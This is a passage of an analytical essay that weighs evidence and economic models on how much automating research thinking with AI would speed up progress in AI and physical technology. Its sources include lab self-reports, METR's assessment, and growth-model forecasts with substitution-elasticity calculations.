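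But an agent that chooses better experiments needs fewer of them. In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) measured how much compute good judgement saves. They set eight research problems, each with a budget of 40 hours on one H100 chip. The AI model under test chose the experiments and interpreted the results, while a separate agent, the same for every model, wrote the code. Twenty-four human experts worked under the same rules, and each model was compared with the best human attempt at each problem. Anthropic's Opus 5.5 matched the experts' score with 2.3 times less compute, about 17 hours instead of 40, though the margin of error is wide, from 1.15 to 4.4 times.

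This is direct evidence that thinking can replace compute, at least on small problems. When Jaffe and Sherburn made an older model, Opus 5, think longer while its experiments ran, it became about 1.4 times as efficient with compute, although that gain is within the margin of error. It began to predict results and to decide beforehand when to abandon an experiment. In a separate test, the best models' predictions of experimental scores closed about half the gap between a naive guess and the best possible prediction.

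The models' judgement is still limited. The compute they need to match a given score has halved about every three months since December 2025, but the quality of their final results, ignoring compute, has doubled only about every 15 months. None of the 540 model submissions that Jaffe and Sherburn classified contained a truly new component, and neither did any of the human experts' submissions. When Jaffe and Sherburn withheld the scoring method, which is also unavailable in most real research, the two models they tested became about half as efficient, though four problems were too few to be sure.

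*RSI Arena* (2026) compares ten agents that each had up to 1,000 hours of chip time to train a language model. People who rated the models did not find that agents using more compute produced better ones. They preferred the model from Gemini 3.8 Flash, which used 19 hours, to two models whose agents had each used about 1,000. Because the agents differed in ability, the comparison can't show what more compute would have done for any one of them, but something other than chips evidently limited these agents.

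### What the laboratories say about themselves

The most striking figures come from AI companies, which have a commercial interest in them and rarely let outsiders check them. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* says that Claude, its AI model, wrote more than 80 per cent of the code the company adopted in May 2026. Its engineers merged eight times as much code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, though Anthropic says this increase almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. In a March poll of 130 research staff, the median estimate was that they produced about four times as much as they would without AI. Anthropic thinks the true figure was somewhat lower.

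Thomas Kwa, a METR researcher writing in his own name, considered what the extra code implies. One reader worked out that if coding and other work had to go together in fixed proportions, someone who spent half the day on each could at most double their output. An eightfold rise in code means engineers now write far more code for each hour of other work, either because code can partly replace that work or because much of the code has little value. Another reader thought that teams were testing more ideas but finding good ones about as often as before.

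Anthropic reports new bottlenecks. People could not review code as fast as Claude wrote it, and staff had far more ideas and tools than the company could pursue. The review bottleneck is a shortage of human thinking, so automating one part of cognitive labour has made another part scarce.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) gives more modest measurements. It estimates that the company's agents could complete 46 per cent of research tasks that take a person two to four hours, up from 23 per cent in March. The agents succeeded at 79 per cent of tasks that involved monitoring a training run, but at only 25 per cent of those that involved writing code to run finished models. OpenAI also asked its researchers what they would give up to keep the best coding agents for three months. The median answer was 30 per cent of their team's compute or, in a separate question, 40 per cent of its staff.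 The researchers were guessing about a trade that nobody has made, but their answers suggest that they see agents as a partial replacement for both compute and staff.

In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam uses internal data from OpenAI and Google to argue that agents handle much shorter tasks in real work than in benchmarks, and that the gap is growing. Benchmarks favour tasks that a computer can mark as right or wrong, but researchers often have to work out what would count as success.

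The closest thing to an outside check is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which drew on 11 weeks of access to the company's data and staff. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, Anthropic's models had improved since October 2025 about 1.9 times as fast as before (range 1.5 to 2.8). METR was confident that the company had not achieved this by increasing its training compute faster. METR attributed about 80 per cent of the acceleration to AI, with a lot of uncertainty, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026).

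If METR is right, extra thinking sped up research at Anthropic without compute growing any faster, so a shortage of thinking had partly limited that research. Compute may still have mattered, since the company's supply kept growing throughout. Staff using the newest internal model estimated that they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. METR regarded these estimates as very weak evidence because people answered quickly in an informal poll. Taken literally, a 12-fold gain for individuals and a roughly twofold gain for the company would fit Amdahl's law if about half of the work had not sped up at all.

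The index of test scores behind the 1.9 may exaggerate real improvement, since it measures tasks that are easy to check. Progress from 2023 to 2025 may also have been unusually slow. Anthropic had the right to redact confidential information and removed the majority of what METR found most informative, so readers can't examine it. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defended the redactions in a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He wrote that the details were commercially sensitive and could help other developers go faster. METR saw no major shortage of compute, data or new methods that would stop progress in the next 12 months, but said it had changed its mind about this several times during the work and was not confident in the conclusion.

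## What each answer implies for automating thought alone

Anthropic's compute kept growing during the period METR studied, so we cannot tell from its record what abundant thinking would do by itself. Forecasters have to reason about a case in which cognitive labour becomes perhaps a thousand times as plentiful while everything else grows at its usual rate. That rate varies between fields. Cunningham and colleagues assume that the compute AI companies use for experiments triples every year, whereas a chemical firm's laboratories may grow by a few per cent. If equipment strictly limited both fields, progress in each would continue at its old pace, which is fast for AI and slow for chemistry.

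### What the four answers predict

If thinking was the main limit, automating it should greatly speed up progress in both software and physical technology. BASF's chemists, for example, would have found their ammonia catalyst after a few tests instead of 6,500. The speed-up would fade only as researchers duplicated each other's work and ideas became harder to find.

If capital and materials were the limit, extra thinking brings a burst of progress and then a ceiling, as in the growth models' ceiling formula. That ceiling rises only as fast as the physical inputs grow. It may be high in programming, because most programmers need little compute, but developing a drug or a battery still requires specimens, equipment and trials.

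If demand was the limit, making thinking free helps mainly by making small markets worth serving. The railway coupling in Schmookler's argument cost $10,000 to develop and paid only if the industry bought more than $10 million worth. If $6,000 of that cost was thinking and became free, a $4 million market would be enough. But free thinking would not make a railway that needs one good coupling buy ten. Software developers spend almost their whole budget on thinking, so a program for a dozen users could become worth writing, even if total downloads stay as flat as Demirer, Musolff and Yang found them.

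If slow adoption was the limit, automating thought alone would produce designs faster than owners could use them. It might produce a factory layout good enough to justify scrapping the old building, but otherwise owners would still wait for the building to wear out. Software can reach users in a day, but firms may take years to reorganise their work around it, as French mill owners did with spinning machines. Slow sales would also delay the lessons designers can learn only from seeing a product in use.

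| What held the past back | Software, once thought is abundant | Physical technology, once thought is abundant |
|---|---|---|
| Thinking | Large speed-up | Large speed-up |
| Capital and materials | Speed-up to a ceiling that rises with compute | Smaller speed-up, then a pace set by laboratories and plant |
| Demand | Many more programs for small groups of users | More products for small markets, few extra for large ones |
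| Slow adoption | Better programs that firms take years to use well | Designs accumulate while owners keep old plant |

All four can be partly true, since they concern different stages of technical change. Most forecasters combine two or three of them.

### Forecasts for technology as a whole

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, takes a middle position in his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*. Besides intelligence, he says, research needs time for cells to grow, data, permission from regulators, and systems simple enough to predict. He expects these needs to hold AI back at first and clever researchers to find ways around many of them later. For biology, he guesses that AI could bring 50 to 100 years of progress in five to ten years.

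He argues from history that a few discoveries, perhaps one a year, produced much of the progress in biology, and that people could have made many of them sooner. Scientists had known about CRISPR, part of the bacterial immune system, since the 1980s, but took about 25 years to turn it into a tool for editing genes.

A tenfold speed-up is easier to believe for discoveries like this than for finished drugs. About 7.9 per cent of drugs that enter American trials reach the market, so getting ten times as many approved drugs from the same number of trials would need a success rate of 79 per cent. Amodei argues that trials are slow largely because most drugs have only small effects, and that a drug with a large effect gets through faster. The Covid-19 vaccines fit that argument, but he must assume that better thinking would often find such drugs.

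In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse come closer to the view that thinking was the limit. They write that the supply of skilled researchers has historically driven and limited technological progress, though institutions and culture mattered too. Their historical support is thin. They cite two empirical studies, and one of them, by Borjas and Doran, found little sign that the arrival of Soviet mathematicians raised total output.

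They expect AI to bring a century of progress in less than a decade, and they calculate how much extra thinking that would take from an equation like Jones's:

growth rate of technology = constant × S^0.75 × A^(−2.4)

Here S is research effort and A is the level of technology. The exponent 0.75 allows for duplicated work, and −2.4 for ideas becoming harder to find. Technology grows ten times as fast when S rises 21.5-fold, since 10^(1/0.75) is 21.5. Research effort must then grow by 40 per cent a year to keep up that pace as ideas become harder to find. After ten years, effort would be about 620 times its starting level (21.5 × 1.4^10).

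MacAskill and Moorhouse then split research effort into cognitive labour, C, and physical inputs, P, which they give a 30 per cent share:

S = C^0.7 × P^0.3

If physical inputs (P) stay fixed, thinking (C) has to rise 80-fold for a tenfold speed-up, since 10^(1/(0.7 × 0.75)) is 80. That is 3.7 times the paper's 21.5-fold increase. Keeping up the pace then takes 57 per cent more thinking each year instead of 40 per cent, so the total increase over ten years is about 7,400-fold, which is within the 10,000-fold increase the paper allows for. Even in the paper's conservative scenario, AI research effort grows ten-million-fold in the decade after it matches human effort, so physical inputs barely affect the paper's conclusion.

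The reason is that their formula multiplies C^0.7 by P^0.3, which assumes an elasticity of substitution of exactly one and therefore no ceiling. The next table changes only the elasticity.

| Elasticity of substitution | Extra thinking needed for a tenfold speed-up | Largest possible initial speed-up |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80-fold | no limit |
| 0.8 | 330-fold | 37-fold |
| 0.7 | no amount is enough | 8-fold |
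| 0.5 | no amount is enough | 2.5-fold |

Growiec and colleagues estimated that the elasticity of substitution between labor and capital in American research is 0.7 to 0.8. If physical inputs stay fixed, automating thought could produce a century of progress in a decade at 0.8, but not at 0.7.

MacAskill and Moorhouse reply that overall progress is an average, so mathematics, computer science and theory could supply the century of progress even if medicine stood still. They also expect firms to plan experiments far more carefully and pay for more of them. One weakness in the argument about averages, which they acknowledge in a footnote, is that an industry shrinks as a share of the economy as it becomes more productive if people want only so much more of its product. A century of progress in mathematics without one in medicine would also be very different from the last hundred years.

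Jones and Tonetti use an account of past automation to forecast much slower growth. They divided the work of American industries into tasks, asked ChatGPT to estimate when machines took over each one, and calculated that about 87 per cent of the growth in total factor productivity from 1950 to 2023 would not have happened if machines had taken over no more tasks after 1950. In private business as a whole, machines improved at their tasks 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people improved at theirs. But when machines take over no new tasks, the work that people still do soon limits the gains from better machines.

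The 87 per cent falls to 57 if tasks are even harder to substitute for one another, and Jones and Tonetti call their measurement of automation "heroic". The figure also doesn't divide the credit between thinking and capital, because somebody had to invent each machine. For AI, it supports Benjamin Jones's conclusion that the number of tasks machines take over matters most.

Jones and Tonetti calculate what would happen if AI did a third of the economy's work, roughly its cognitive tasks, with infinite productivity. National output would rise by only about 18 per cent with their preferred elasticity of substitution between tasks of 0.3, but would more than triple with an elasticity of 0.75. The calculation leaves out any effect this would have on invention.

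Their long-run projections include the feedback between automation and ideas, in which each produces more of the other. If machines keep improving as they have in private business generally, growth rises from 2 per cent a year to only 2.5 per cent by 2075, and incomes in 2060 are 13 per cent above the old trend. If all machines improve as fast as they have in the computer industry, growth approaches 10 per cent by 2040, and incomes in the model become infinite before 2060 unless some essential tasks always need people. They call the paper preliminary and regard the two cases as extremes.

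In the model, research uses the same mix of people and machines as the rest of the economy, so both projections treat AI as general automation. Neither shows what would happen if thought alone became abundant. The slow case is therefore less relevant to a sudden, large increase in AI researchers, although the point about the slowest tasks still applies.

### Forecasts for AI research

AI research is the field where automating thought alone is most likely to speed up progress, because it needs little else. In a note on compute for Forethought, Tom Davidson makes the most detailed case that progress in AI software could accelerate even with a fixed stock of chips. His best argument is that researchers need compute only to run experiments, and more efficient algorithms let them run more experiments on the same chips. If an algorithm becomes twice as efficient, they can run twice as many experiments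 on models of the same ability.

One reply is that only experiments near the size of the best models are informative, and better algorithms do not make those more numerous. Whitfill and Wu found no substitution between thinking and compute when they made this assumption. Davidson answers that the world can run fewer such experiments than a decade ago, because the largest training runs grew faster than the total supply of compute, yet progress in algorithms did not slow. Perhaps large experiments mattered little, or perhaps extra thinking made up for having fewer of them, since companies hired many more researchers over the same period. Either explanation helps his case, at least for changes as large as those of the past decade.

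Davidson also judges elasticity estimates by the ceiling they imply on progress. With equal cost shares and an elasticity of 0.7, even an unlimited number of superhuman researchers could make AI software improve only about six times as fast as today. He finds any ceiling below ten times today's speed implausible, since such researchers could learn from smaller experiments, stop failing ones early and improve every program involved. He cites a survey of eight AI researchers, whose median guess was that progress would be six times as fast if everyone at a company matched its best researcher instead of its median one.

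These are informed guesses, and Davidson admits that a sceptic could accept a low ceiling. The closest measurement, Jaffe and Sherburn's 2.3-fold saving in compute on small problems, is far less than tenfold. Davidson gives a 10 to 40 per cent chance of an extreme acceleration, in which software improvements alone would be worth a 100,000-fold increase in training compute within a year.

Cunningham and colleagues looked for a threshold that companies could measure. They multiply three numbers, and acceleration sustains itself if the product is above one:

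(return to research) × (extra research effort per point of AI capability) × (points gained from better algorithms) > 1

They measure capability with Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, which combines many test scores. They set the return to research at 1 because algorithmic efficiency and research effort both seem to have roughly tripled each year. Each 2.7-fold gain in efficiency adds about 6.5 points to the index. The middle number therefore has to exceed 1/6.5, which means each extra point has to raise research effort by more than about 15 per cent.

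They estimate the actual figure at 9 per cent. Anthropic's staff reported that AI had made them four times as productive, and Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than the model Anthropic released with its first coding agent in early 2025. A fourfold gain over 16 points is 9 per cent a point (4^(1/16) = 1.09). Cunningham and colleagues think the reported fourfold gain is very likely too high, which would make the true figure lower. But 9 per cent is an average, and the gain per point has probably been rising.

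The 12-fold gain that Anthropic's staff reported to METR in October would just reach the threshold if it had come from the same 16 points. But they were using a newer model that presumably scores higher, so the gain per point would be smaller.

Naam, a technology writer who forecast cheap solar power early, thinks the loop would have to be five to ten times stronger to sustain itself. In Cunningham and colleagues' formula, a loop that weak corresponds to a productivity gain of 1.3-fold to 1.6-fold over the 16 points, instead of fourfold. Technical workers in a METR survey they cite reported gains of 1.4-fold to 2-fold, which is closer to Naam's range than to Anthropic's. Much of the disagreement is therefore about how much AI helps researchers now.

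Naam relies on OpenAI's record of its own research tasks. Without human help, OpenAI's models finished 86 per cent of the tasks that take a person less than 15 minutes. If failures were independent and the models never corrected their own mistakes, they would complete 20 such tasks in a row only 5 per cent of the time. Models correct some mistakes, so this figure is too low, but research that takes weeks needs far more than 20 steps. Naam expects superhuman results in fields where computers can check answers, such as formal mathematics, but doubts that a runaway acceleration will follow without a major conceptual breakthrough.

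Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, separates two kinds of improvement. Capability is the share of research tasks that AI can do at all, and efficiency is how much research AI does per unit of compute on those tasks. With compute and human staff fixed, both have to improve fast enough for acceleration to sustain itself. If only efficiency improves, the tasks that still need people limit overall progress. If only capability improves, companies spread the same chips over more tasks and gain no extra AI labour.

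Tadepalli expresses each kind of improvement as a return that must exceed one. His central estimates are 3.45 for capability and 1.07 for efficiency, so efficiency is more likely to be the constraint. He ran 200,000 simulations with inputs drawn from the range of published estimates, and both returns exceeded one in 49 per cent of them. He warns that this 49 per cent is not the probability of a self-sustaining acceleration. Published estimates of efficiency progress differ by a factor of ten. Learning the true rate would remove 45 per cent of the uncertainty about the outcome.

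Tadepalli's estimate of 1.07 for the return depends on whether thinking or capital drove past progress. He divides the growth of efficiency (0.92 a year, in logarithms) by the growth of research staff (0.86), which treats staff as the only input behind the past gains. If half of the input was compute for experiments, and that compute tripled every year, the combined input grew by about 0.98 a year and the return falls to 0.94. Acceleration would then die out. He acknowledges that his model also leaves out the compute that companies need for experiments and training.

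*Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* (Trammell, 2026) adds a limit that none of the historical answers includes. Two teams that do the same research produce no more than one team would, so extra researchers help only if they can divide the work, do the parts at the same time and combine the results. No number of today's engineers could double a robot factory's productivity in ten minutes, because they have to find, build and test improvements in sequence. AI research also has sequential steps, since parts of a training run have to wait for earlier parts to finish.

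Trammell thinks that in the past a shortage of researchers usually mattered more than the difficulty of dividing up their work. Even if he is right, the future could be different, because the number of AI researchers may grow much faster than the ability to coordinate them. If coordination improves as fast as their number grows, the usual forecasts hold. If it lags, growth accelerates more slowly and may settle at a higher but steady rate. AI agents that share files and start with the same knowledge should be easier to coordinate than people, which could bring a large but limited one-time gain.

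MacAskill and Moorhouse illustrate how much this could matter by replacing the power of S in their equation with the logarithm of S, so each tenfold increase in researchers adds the same amount to the growth rate. The ten-million-fold increase then makes progress only about 13 times as fast, even before allowing for ideas becoming harder to find.

### Objections to using the past

AI might change the ratio of thinking to equipment far more than it has ever changed before, which was also Forethought's objection to economists' estimates of substitution. This weakens confident claims that there is a low limit on the progress that automating thought alone could bring. It equally weakens MacAskill and Moorhouse's forecast, which extrapolates the same kind of formula over seven orders of magnitude.

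AI research itself is a partial exception, because compute per researcher has risen by a factor of thousands since 2012. If researchers and compute were hard to substitute for each other, compute should now be a tiny share of companies' spending. With an elasticity of 0.7 and equal shares at the start, a thousandfold rise would cut compute's share from 50 per cent to about 5. But researchers' salaries are only about a third of the cost of training models, according to an estimate that Cunningham and colleagues cite. This is good evidence against a low elasticity if compute means calculations, but not if researchers need large experiments, because the number of those per researcher has not risen.

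Another objection is that better thinking may reduce the need for experiments, factories and equipment. This has happened before, as with simulated circuits and genetic evidence about drugs. But the historical record has no examples of thinkers better than the best people, and MacAskill and Moorhouse imagine firms spending the equivalent of millions of years of thought on designing their experiments.

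In the Manhattan Project, such thinkers could have calculated in advance that xenon would shut down the Hanford reactor, but they would still have had to measure how often reactor-made plutonium splits. Better thinking replaces experiments whose results follow from what people already know. The share of such experiments probably differs between fields as much as the elasticity does.

Finally, AI may speed up the growth of the other inputs. Companies that earn more from AI can buy more compute, as individual firms already have. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect earnings from robots to fund more robots in the same way. In their example, a $100,000 robot works five times as many hours as an employee on $50,000 a year, so each year it does $250,000 worth of work for about $25,000 in running costs. It pays for itself in less than six months, and an owner who reinvested everything could double the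 number of robots in that time.

The example assumes that a robot can fully replace the employee, which current robots cannot, and that the price of the work does not fall as robots multiply. The steam engine is a useful precedent. Engines drained the mines that fuelled them, but the supply of mechanics, shafts and buyers limited the pace of growth. Robots could supply the mechanics and perhaps dig the shafts, but they would not provide buyers or permission to build. Cunningham and colleagues report that local opposition contributed to the cancellation of at least 20 American data centre projects in the first three months of 2026.

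This objection changes the forecast but does not refute the historical evidence. Anyone who expects AI to cause rapid progress by building robots and factories accepts that thinking alone would not be enough. Their forecast depends on how quickly thinking can produce the other things progress needs.

### Disagreements that history can and cannot settle

Historians could test several of these claims with existing records. Potter's dates show the gap between an enabling technology and the invention that followed it, but not how much of that time was spent thinking and how much building and testing. Laboratory notebooks and letters would show how the time was divided.

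Economists could also get better estimates of substitution from fields where one input became very cheap, such as weather forecasting, circuit design and the study of protein structures, which all have long records of costs and results. They could estimate the elasticity for each field separately and see whether it rose as researchers reorganised their work, as Forethought expects. They could use records of projects that expanded very fast to test Trammell's view that dividing up the work was seldom the main difficulty.

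Historical records can't measure the value of thinking that is better than any person's, or of a million researchers who start with identical knowledge. Experiments with AI agents could come closer. Trammell suggests giving the same problem, such as the NanoGPT speedrun, to larger and larger teams of agents to find the point where extra agents mostly duplicate each other's work. Cunningham and colleagues would like AI companies to give research teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and compute. As a cheaper alternative, they suggest asking managers how much faster they would go with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both.

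Even those experiments would not settle the disagreement over whether any essential task will always need people. Jones and Tonetti simulated one future in which machines eventually do everything and another in which 3 per cent of tasks always need a person. Growth eventually explodes in the first and falls back to about 0.5 per cent a year in the second. In their slower projection, the two paths are indistinguishable for the next 75 years.
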